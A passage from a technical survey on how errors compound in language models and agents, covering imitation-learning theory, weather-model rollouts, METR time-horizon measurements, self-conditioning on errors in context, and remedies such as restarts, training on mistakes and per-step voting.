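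The slower growth of $k$ is an assumption, and the measurement doesn't support it. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, success still falls exponentially, about 11 times more slowly than if all tokens were key. Arbuzov and colleagues support a limit on $k$ by citing a method that compressed its context by 99% and lost less than 1.5% in accuracy. This shows that a language model needed little of its input on those tasks, but it doesn't show that a longer output contains no more decisions. In a program, every new function adds names, units and limits to get right, so the number of decisions probably grows roughly in proportion to the code. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their model gives a good reason to doubt a uniform error rate, but it can't yet predict how long an output can be.

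### What a learner does where its teacher never went

The way language models are trained may also cause errors to compound. In teacher forcing, the model learns to predict each token from the true preceding tokens. In use, it has to continue from its own tokens, including its mistakes, which it hasn't been trained to do. The harm that results from this mismatch is called exposure bias. In 2015 Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which replaces some of the true tokens in training with tokens the model generated.

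Research on learning from demonstrations had already worked out how costly the mismatch can be. In behaviour cloning, a learner trains to copy the actions of a teacher, such as a human driver. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the states that the teacher visits. A first mistake might take the car to the edge of the road, where the driver never went. The demonstrations contain no guidance for that state, so in the worst case the learner gets every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step $t$ of $T$ then costs $T-t+1$ steps, and the expected number of wrong steps is at most

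$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

Ross and Bagnell described this quadratic growth in 2010, and it is usually written as $\varepsilon T^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the expected number of wrong steps is up to 50, compared with 0.1 for a learner that gets back on course immediately.

DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, trains the learner on states it reaches itself. The learner first trains on demonstrations and then performs the task. The teacher labels each state the learner reached with the correct action. These examples join the training data, the learner trains again, and the cycle repeats. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is now measured on the learner's own states, so the expected number of mistakes is about $\varepsilon T$. The total cost is also of order $\varepsilon T$ if the teacher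 could recover from any single mistake within a limited number of steps. Learning what to do next doesn't help after an irrecoverable mistake, such as driving off a cliff. The method also needs a teacher who can label unfamiliar states, which is expensive with people but easier when a stronger model does the labelling.

### When log loss avoids the problem

In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra showed that plain imitation need not do worse on longer outputs. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Language models train on log loss, the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model gives to the true tokens. By the chain rule, this sum equals the negative log probability of the whole text, so a model trained to predict one token at a time under teacher forcing is already fitting whole sequences.

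Suppose the true source of the text is one of $M$ candidate models, and the program picks the candidate with the lowest loss on $N$ training sequences. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D^2 \le \frac{2\ln(M/\delta)}{N}.$$

Here $D$ is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, in this case the model's and the source's distributions over whole outputs. If each output gets a quality score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most $D$ below the source's. With a million candidates, 100,000 sequences and $\delta = 0.01$, $D$ is at most 0.019. The formula does not include sequence length, so the bound is the same for 100 tokens as for 100,000.

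This does not contradict Ross and Bagnell, who started from a given error rate per step, whereas the newer result starts from a given number of demonstrations. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so the error per step can fall as the length grows, which LeCun's first premise rules out. The guarantee needs complete sequences of the relevant length, and the number of candidates must not grow with that length. It also compares the model only with its source, so a model trained on careless text will make about as many errors as that text contains.

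The most doubtful condition is that the true source is among the candidates. The class of models is misspecified when it isn't, as happens when a small model copies a much larger one, or when the person who wrote the text had information that the model lacks. Rohatgi and colleagues show that log loss can then amplify errors. In the cases they construct, the best available model has a squared distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the source, but training selects a model whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, where $H$ is the sequence length. Ignoring constants, a best squared distance of 0.0001 becomes 0.1 for outputs of 1,000 tokens. LeCun's formula also grows linearly with length at first, because $1-(1-e)^n$ is close to $ne$ while $ne$ is small.

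The data contain enough information to avoid this growth. An estimator that compares whole distributions keeps the penalty constant at any length, but it takes an impractical amount of computation. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method based on summing per-step losses has a penalty of order $H$ in the worst case, including methods such as DAgger, in which a teacher labels the learner's own states. DAgger therefore solves the problem of unfamiliar states but does not remove this penalty when the model is too limited to match its teacher. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely for a simplified class of language models.

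These are worst cases, and the theory doesn't measure how badly misspecified today's large models are. It does show that generating one token at a time is not enough to make errors compound. They can compound because the model is too limited, was trained on too few examples, or was never trained to recover from errors.

### Weather models, where the truth is known

Compounding errors are hard to measure in text because a text can continue correctly in many ways. Weather forecasts are easier to check because they can soon be compared with the actual weather. Many learned weather models predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead and then use that prediction as the next input, so a ten-day forecast is a rollout of many such steps.

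GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts the weather six hours ahead at each step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Its developers trained it for 300,000 updates on single steps, then for another 11,000 on rollouts that lengthened from 2 steps to 12, so that it could learn from inputs that contained its own errors. The gradient passed back through the whole rollout. Versions trained on shorter rollouts were more accurate in the first days and less accurate later. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also used rollout training for AIFS, a learned model that it began running operationally in 2025.

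Part of the gain at long range comes from blurring the forecasts. GraphCast's training penalises squared error, and when the future is uncertain, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm could be in either of two places, that average shows a weaker storm spread over both. Longer training rollouts involve more uncertainty, so they encourage more blurring, which improves the average score but produces unrealistic weather.

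Google DeepMind's GenCast (2024) samples one possible next state instead of predicting an average. It was trained on single 12-hour steps, yet its 15-day forecasts, which take 30 steps, beat the European Centre's leading ensemble forecast on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. A model trained on single steps can therefore be accurate over long rollouts. A likely reason is that a sampled state resembles real weather, so the next step starts from input similar to the training data, whereas averaged states look less and less like that data. GenCast differs from GraphCast in other ways too, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

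Forecast errors would grow even in a perfect model, because the atmosphere is chaotic. In 2023 Selz and Craig made tiny changes to the starting state of Pangu-Weather, another learned model, and found that the resulting differences grew far more slowly than in the real atmosphere. If the model were right, weather would be predictable almost without limit. A learned loop's gain can therefore be too low as well as too high, and a forecaster who judged the model only by how little its rollouts diverged would miss the fault.

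### Measured task lengths and the half-life of an agent

For agents, the most direct evidence comes from the length of the tasks they finish. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure called the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, runs each agent several times on the same tasks, and fits the curve

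$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $S(t)$ is the agent's success rate on tasks that take a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it falls. The 50% time horizon is $h$. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can run.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a simpler curve fitted about as well. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens, except that Ord estimated the failure rate from data. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. The 99% horizon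 should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or less than a minute for that model. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes.

Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general curve, the Weibull, in which the probability of success on a task of length $t$ is $\exp(-(t/s)^k)$, where $s$ is a time scale. The hazard is constant if $k=1$ and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is lower. The estimates of $k$ were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, lowering $k$ from 1 to 0.6 raises predicted success on a 24-hour task from 25% to 35%, but cuts the 99% horizon from ten minutes to 37 seconds. METR's curve fitted slightly better than the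 Weibull and gave a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The data aren't sufficient to choose between the two curves, so the horizon at the reliability much real work requires is largely unknown.

The falling hazard may not describe what happens within a task either. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but half of the tasks have a half-life of 10 hours and the other half 1 hour. Average success is 50% at 2.6 hours. At 5.2 hours a single constant hazard would give 25%, but the average is 36%, because most of the remaining successes are on the easier tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any METR curve with $\beta$ of 1 or less can arise from a mixture of constant-hazard tasks, and that the same curve is equally compatible with a hazard that rises during each task.

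Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks near that length and always failed on another third. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every such task, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

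Repeated runs can help separate the two effects. In Zhao's model, if every task has a constant hazard, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon, however much tasks differ in difficulty. In METR's data it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4 on average, which would imply that the hazard rises during a task. But this assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption on two open models, using a task whose steps a program could check. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the early steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. The chance of an error at a given step can therefore depend on the length of the whole task, so we can't tell from horizon data alone whether agents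 become more or less error-prone as they work.

### How much weight the horizons can bear

The horizons are rough estimates. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, but at 7 hours 11 minutes when it counted only tasks that had never been public. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The human completion times are also noisy, since about a fifth of individual attempts differed from the estimated true time by more than a factor of three. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it had at the time.

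The same multiple of human time can also add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could still shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

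In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-4, released the same year LeCun made his argument, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Under the constant-hazard model, an increase from 4 minutes to 40 hours means that the failure rate per minute of human work fell by a factor of 600. LeCun accepted that training could lower the error rate, but a decline this large removes most of his argument's practical force for tasks of this kind.

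Other kinds of work look much less favourable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use. At 80% success, the estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the METR estimates from a general index of model capabilities, so these ratios don't compare two direct measurements. A large gap is still plausible, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when reviewers judged the work as a whole. Automatic scoring can also show developers exactly where an agent failed. Much office work has no such check, so mistakes there are harder to repair and count.

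## Repeating and correcting mistakes already in the context

METR's time horizons don't show whether agents become more error-prone as they work. A more direct test is to keep the task fixed and change only the record of what the model has done so far. If wrong answers in that record lead to more wrong answers, the feedback loop through the context is self-reinforcing, and a run that starts badly will tend to get worse.

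### A running sum with a rewritten history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task whose only difficulty is its length. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the user gives one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. In the main experiments, the models had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

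Under the horizon formula, a constant error rate would also produce such a decline. Sinha and colleagues therefore tracked turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the change from the previous total to the new one is correct, even if the previous total was wrong. Turn accuracy still fell as the runs went on.

The growing length of the context or the errors in it could explain this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones in the same format at a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contains no errors, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from length. The length is the same at every error rate, so any further drop at higher error rates must come from the errors.

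Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer, but self-conditioning did not shrink with size. Three models with over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but did worse as the share of errors rose.

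*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for how such an effect could build up. Let $q_t$ be the chance of an error at step $t$ and $\bar q$ its value with a clean history, and suppose that each earlier error adds a fixed amount $c$. Then

$$q_t \approx \bar q + c\sum_{j<t} q_j, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q_t \approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}.$$

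The error rate thus has a gain of $1+c$ per step. With $\bar q = 0.001$ and $c = 0.05$, it rises from 0.1% at the first step to about 12.5% at step 100. These numbers are only an illustration, since $c$ is not fitted to data. The formula fails once $q_t$ approaches 1, and it assumes that the number of past errors matters. If their share matters instead, as in the earlier example with $p = 0.01 + 0.1x$, the error rate levels off.

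### A failed attempt at the same problem

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the context contains a complete wrong solution to the problem at hand, rather than errors from earlier turns as in the running sum. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. They collected solutions from the strongest open-weight models and kept the problems that those models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each of the 11 models then attempted these problems either from scratch or with one or two of the wrong solutions in its prompt and an instruction to check them first. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ten problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem.

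| Model | From scratch | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 |

Cheng and colleagues report a typical loss of 10 to 20 percentage points, an effect they call contextual drag. The strongest models lost little in these tests, although GPT-5's score fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on the 2025 problems. The researchers tested the proprietary models only on mathematics, where some already had near-perfect scores.

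New solutions also resembled the wrong ones. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each attempt can be written as an expression tree, and the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another measures how much two attempts differ. Attempts made with a wrong solution in the context took fewer edits to turn into that solution than attempts made from scratch.

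A wrong solution in the context can lower a model's accuracy even when the model knows that it is wrong. Cheng and colleagues stated in the prompt that the solution was incorrect and warned against copying the answer, but accuracy still fell substantially on most tests. They also separately examined the runs in which the model itself had judged the solution incorrect. In these, the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than when solving the problem from scratch, while GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its normal level.

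Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, describe a similar failure in which a bad context lowers a model's accuracy and narrows the range of its answers. They study wrong solutions suggested by a user and the assistant's own earlier wrong replies. Neither requires an attack on the model. For example, a user who doesn't notice a bug in the assistant's code leaves a wrong reply in the context by continuing the conversation.

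### Errors in conversations and agent runs

Errors do cluster outside such experiments. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 38.6% of the time after a wrong turn and 6.3% of the time after a correct one. But this pattern can arise even if no error influences another. Suppose the model errs 60% of the time in a tenth of conversations, which concern hard cases, and 3% of the time in the rest. It will then be wrong on 42% of turns that follow an error and 5.5% of turns that follow a correct answer.

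Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, faced the same difficulty in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without a failed action, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. They then paused runs midway and continued each one in several versions, with the household in the same state and the same number of actions left. Adding three failed actions that changed nothing lowered success by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points, much less than the 33.4-point gap in the raw comparison. Adding three neutral turns of equal length lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9 points, so about two-thirds of the drop came from the extra text and a third from the fact that the text recorded failures.

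In chat, much of the earlier text may be unnecessary. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, gave four models real conversations with either the full history or one of four reduced versions. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers at least as good as those from the full history. Keeping only the latest exchange was often enough too, and these versions used about an eighth of the context. One reason is that 36.4% of users' follow-up requests made sense on their own. But deleting the whole history made answers clearly worse.

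Huang and colleagues also found errors that came directly from earlier replies. In one conversation, a user asked for code using a method called UMAP, then asked for t-SNE instead. The model carried over a distance measure that was wrong for the new code when the earlier reply was in its context, but wrote correct code without that reply. The main experiment can't show how much worse a model's own errors are than anyone else's, because the replies in the history came from the recorded conversations, not the models under test.

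### Why thinking helped with sums but not with competition problems

Thinking models write out long reasoning before each answer, and reinforcement learning has trained them to use it. When Sinha and colleagues switched thinking on in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. But in tests by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-32B scored 24 points lower with a single wrong solution in its context, even though it reasoned at length.

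The results probably differ because the models could ignore errors in the context more easily in the running sum than in the competition problems. In the running sum, the software removed the models' reasoning from earlier turns and left only their totals. The context still held all the words and their values, and the models' reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. In the competition problems, the context held a full worked solution, and the prompt told the model to examine it. The problems were also hard enough that the model often failed even without misleading text, so it couldn't easily find the answer independently.

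Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models towards correct results instead of likely continuations, or removing old reasoning may have weakened the influence of earlier turns. Their other tests don't show which explanation is right. Gemma 3 models prompted to write out their steps still conditioned on their errors, but they had to keep their old reasoning in the context, so they differed from the Qwen3 models in both respects.

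Two studies of other kinds of misleading input also found that reasoning does not always protect models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) put red herrings into 60 graduate economics exam tasks and tested 38 models. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as the others. The red herrings also lowered the share of written reasoning that matched the reference solution from 57.9% to 45.9%. *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions* (2026) asked models two questions in sequence about recordings. In one condition, the thinking version of a model was more likely than the ordinary version to follow a first error with a second. No single experiment has separately varied the difficulty of the task, the form of the error and whether the model needs to read it, so the explanation based on what a model can ignore remains a hypothesis.

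### Does the model continue the pattern in its context?

The usual explanation for self-conditioning is that pretraining teaches a model to predict how a text continues, and a page of sums with many mistakes probably continues with more mistakes. The same ability lets a model learn a task from a few correct examples in its prompt. Sinha and colleagues point out that larger models are better at this kind of learning, which would explain why increasing model size did not prevent self-conditioning.

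One of their failed experiments supports this account. When they deleted the written reasoning from earlier turns, models that had relied on a prompt to reason step by step stopped doing so, even though the instruction was still there. The models had copied the form of the previous turns instead of following the instruction.

A model may not have to recognise the errors as its own. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it may drift towards a "personality" that makes errors. But in *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model's first reasoning and answer had much the same effect whether the prompt showed them as its own previous turn or as another participant's solution. Their presence protected the model against wrong advice when the first answer was right, but blocked correction by good advice when it was wrong. The content of the text seems to matter more here than its supposed author,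 though sticking to one answer may be a different process from making new errors on later questions.

A model might also copy the answer and ignore the reasoning around it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, worked solutions with a wrong final answer. On common-sense questions, the model adopted the wrong answer 76% of the time, whereas corrupting only the reasoning step before the answer lowered accuracy by one percentage point. An experiment that inserts a whole wrong solution therefore can't show whether the model is copying the reasoning or the answer. The tree comparison in the Game of 24 doesn't fully resolve this, because the answer in that game is the arithmetic expression itself.

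Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) try to measure the tendency directly in *Old Habits Die Hard*. They treat a conversation as a Markov chain, like the two-state model of errors above, and measure how consistently it stays in its current state. Such measurements don't identify what inside the network produces the tendency, and Wang and colleagues say their own experiment doesn't either.

### Asking a model to check itself

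The simplest remedy is to tell the model to check its work. Sinha and colleagues did this on every turn of the running sum. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed faster than it did without them. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Repeated checking can also lower accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own solution, its accuracy gradually declined. When the same model instead produced independent solutions and a program took the majority answer, accuracy rose steadily. Each revision has only the previous attempt as new information. If that attempt is wrong, it makes a correction less likely, which lowers the accuracy at which self-correction settles.

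If a developer asks the coding agent whether it is sure about the 300-second timeout, the agent answers using the same weights and much the same text as when it made the mistake, unless it reopens the configuration file. Agents may also be worse at judging their own work than that of others. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising external ones.

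Better models may not solve this problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes an "Error Depth Hypothesis" that stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones lie deeper in the structure of the solution, where the models rarely correct them. If both the error rate and the recovery rate halved, a model would still spend the same share of its time in error.

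### External checks and a clean restart

Tests, compilers and real services provide the missing information. But the experiments with labelled solutions showed that telling a model its attempt failed is often not enough. The result also depends on what the software does with the failed attempt.

The AIME figures for GPT-OSS-20B give a rough estimate of how much clearing failed attempts from the context helps. Suppose a perfect checker rejects wrong answers and the model gets three attempts. If each attempt starts from scratch with a 51.9% chance of success, the model has an 89% chance of solving the problem. If failed attempts stay in the context, the chances of success on the three attempts are 51.9%, 17.5% and 21.3%, and the overall chance drops to 69%. Both totals are probably too high, because the calculation treats attempts as independent and all problems as equally hard. For GPT-5,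 both totals would exceed 99%, so clearing the context would make no practical difference.

In ALFWorld, Wang and colleagues raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points by deleting the latest failed action from a run, and by 13.6 to 20.0 points by deleting the latest two. The two results come from different sets of runs, and deletion also shortens the text, so they don't measure the effect of failures alone. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues found that a Gemma 3 model could continue for longer when they kept only the most recent turns in the context. This worked because the task requires only the latest total.

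Most tasks need more of their history, so deleting everything old would lose useful work. Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning a wrong solution. The model either rewrote it, or first planned a strategy without seeing it and then kept only the steps that fitted the plan. On a set of graduate science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 57.6% from scratch and 22.7% or 34.2% with the original wrong solution, depending on the prompt. It scored 58.4% with the filtered solution but 27.0% with the rewritten one, which was no clear improvement on the original. The model rewrote the solution starting from the faulty text, so the errors probably affected the revision. Filtering was less successful on code, and either method at least doubles the computation.

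An agent's failures also leave traces outside the context. If the software deletes the record of a bad edit but leaves the edit in the code, the agent's context no longer matches the code. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the context and the environment together, so that an agent can return both to an earlier point and resume with information about what it tried. This raised success on long engineering tasks compared with the other methods tested. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) trains a model to decide when to abandon a branch and rewind. These methods work only where the software can restore the environment, so they cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

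### Training on mistakes

Developers can also train a model to respond better to errors. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on artificial examples built from 40,000 wrong and 40,000 correct solutions. In the examples with a wrong solution, the model identified the error and then solved the problem from scratch without mentioning the old attempt. In those with a correct solution, it checked the solution and reused the answer. With a wrong solution in the context, training raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% accuracy from scratch. On the 2025 problems, accuracy rose only from 18.8% to 20.7%. The trained model also made less use of correct solutions, so some of the gain came from relying less on the context overall.

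In reinforcement learning, the model produces complete attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely, including those in which the model made a mistake and recovered. As in DAgger, the model learns in situations it has brought about itself, but from a score for the result instead of a teacher's corrections. Sinha and colleagues trace the idea to work by Ranzato and colleagues in 2015.

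Rewarding a model for its final result does not reliably teach it to recover from errors. Wang and colleagues found that with such training in ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B's overall success rate stayed at about 31%, while its success rate in runs that contained an error rose from 8.2% to 21.0%. On mathematics problems with a code tool, the overall success rate rose from 51.3% to 55.1%, but the success rate in runs with an error fell from 49.3% to 26.2%.

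They then added a second score, the share of tool calls in an attempt that could be executed. The training signal combines the two as

$$A = (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{success}} + \lambda\,A_{\text{valid}},$$

where each $A$ measures how far an attempt is above or below the average for attempts at the same task, in standard deviations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second score. Two attempts with the same result can now get different signals if one of them contained fewer failed calls. Overall success rose to 41.2% in ALFWorld and 58.4% on the mathematics problems. The share of ALFWorld text taken up by failures fell to 2.8%, compared with 8.7% when training rewarded only the result. The method mainly prevents failures that the environment reports. A routine with a five-minute timeout executes without complaint, so this score would count it as a success.

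In *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) erased parts of a model's reasoning during training. Their program divides the output into segments and measures how uncertain the model was about each token. If the model was too uncertain about a segment, the program deletes it and samples a new one from the same starting point, up to a maximum number of tries. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way had an average accuracy of 43.3% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 38.2% for the best of four other training methods. Uncertainty is only a proxy for error, so mistakes the model makes confidently stay in the text.

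### Voting at every step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined a clean context with many independent attempts. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked for one move and the resulting position. It therefore contained no record of earlier failures, but one wrong move would still have ruined the rest of the solution.

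To prevent this, the software kept sampling answers for each move until one answer led every other by $k$ votes. Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes name the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap right and wrong throughout. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the swapped version. This holds for every such pair, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins. For one step and for a task of $s$ steps,

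$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}, \qquad P_{\text{task}} = P_{\text{step}}^{\,s}.$$

Setting $P_{\text{task}}$ to a target $t$ and solving for $k$ gives the smallest sufficient lead:

$$k \ge \frac{\ln\!\left(t^{-1/s}-1\right)}{\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)}.$$

The average number of votes per step is about $k/(2p-1)$. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formulas give:

| Chance that one vote is right | Success with a lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead needed for 95% success | Votes per step at that lead |
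|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% | 8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | about 0% | 34% | 98.9% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 0.999 | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |

Without voting, a model that is right on 99.9% of steps would have about a $10^{-456}$ chance of completing the puzzle. At that accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times less likely, so a task can be about 1,000 times longer with the same reliability. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

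The steps have to be small because votes count only if they match exactly. If one call had to return $m$ moves, all of them would be right with probability $p^m$, and the cost would rise by a factor of roughly $1/p^{m-1}$. With $p = 0.99$, this factor is about 2.7 for blocks of 100 moves and 23,000 for blocks of 1,000.

Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with a lead of 3, and the system made every move correctly. The result shows that a language model with a noticeable error rate can carry out a very long procedure. The procedure was in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model could have found it. Many tasks also don't divide into steps this small, each with one recognisable right answer.

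### When the votes share an error

The formula assumes that every step has the same $p$ and that votes on a step err independently. Neither assumption was quite true, even in this uniform puzzle. At an error rate of about one in a thousand, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. This happened much more often, so the software discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, because both were often signs of confused reasoning. The filter barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which both votes were wrong.

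Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The correct move was to take disk 2 from the third peg. In the sample wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on that peg from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. The wrong votes had the same move but different resulting positions, because some put disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other. The software compared both the move and the position, so it counted these as two different answers. The vote would have been closer if they had all given the same position.

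Voting fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a prompt leads the model to the right answer 40% of the time and to one particular wrong answer the other 60%. Voting until one answer is 3 votes ahead then selects the right one with a probability of 23%. Requiring a lead of 10 lowers this to 1.7%, because more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. With a lead of 3, ten such steps in a million would cut the chance of a perfect run to about one in 2.5 million, even if every other step were correct, but would barely change the average error rate.

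Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, adding noise to it, or using different models, so that one unlucky wording does not affect every vote. Mistakes already in the context can also affect every vote. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote among a Gemma 3 model's answers on every turn, and accuracy improved only slightly. The model answered without written reasoning, and each answer started from the same history, including its errors.

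## Repetition loops and the patterns conversations settle into

Text in the context can reinforce itself even when it contains no mistake. Once a model has written a sentence, that sentence becomes more likely to appear again, and in the worst case the model repeats it until the software cuts it off. Longer exchanges can settle into less obvious patterns, such as alternating between two wordings. Researchers often call these patterns attractors, but the word implies that a loop returns to them after a disturbance, and few studies have tested that.

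### Why a repeated sentence becomes more likely

In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues described a positive feedback loop in which each repetition of a phrase made another repetition more likely. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the model often repeated whole sentences, although only about 0.02% of sentences in its training text repeat the one before.

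The researchers put up to 100 copies of a sentence in the context and tracked the probability of its tokens from copy to copy. After a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than the first time. The probabilities kept rising with more copies and then levelled off. Strings of random words showed the same effect.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to copy as a shortcut. After "I love oranges. I love", it can predict "oranges" by copying the word that followed "I love" last time. Copying often works in ordinary text because names and set phrases recur. But every repetition adds another example to copy, which strengthens the tendency.

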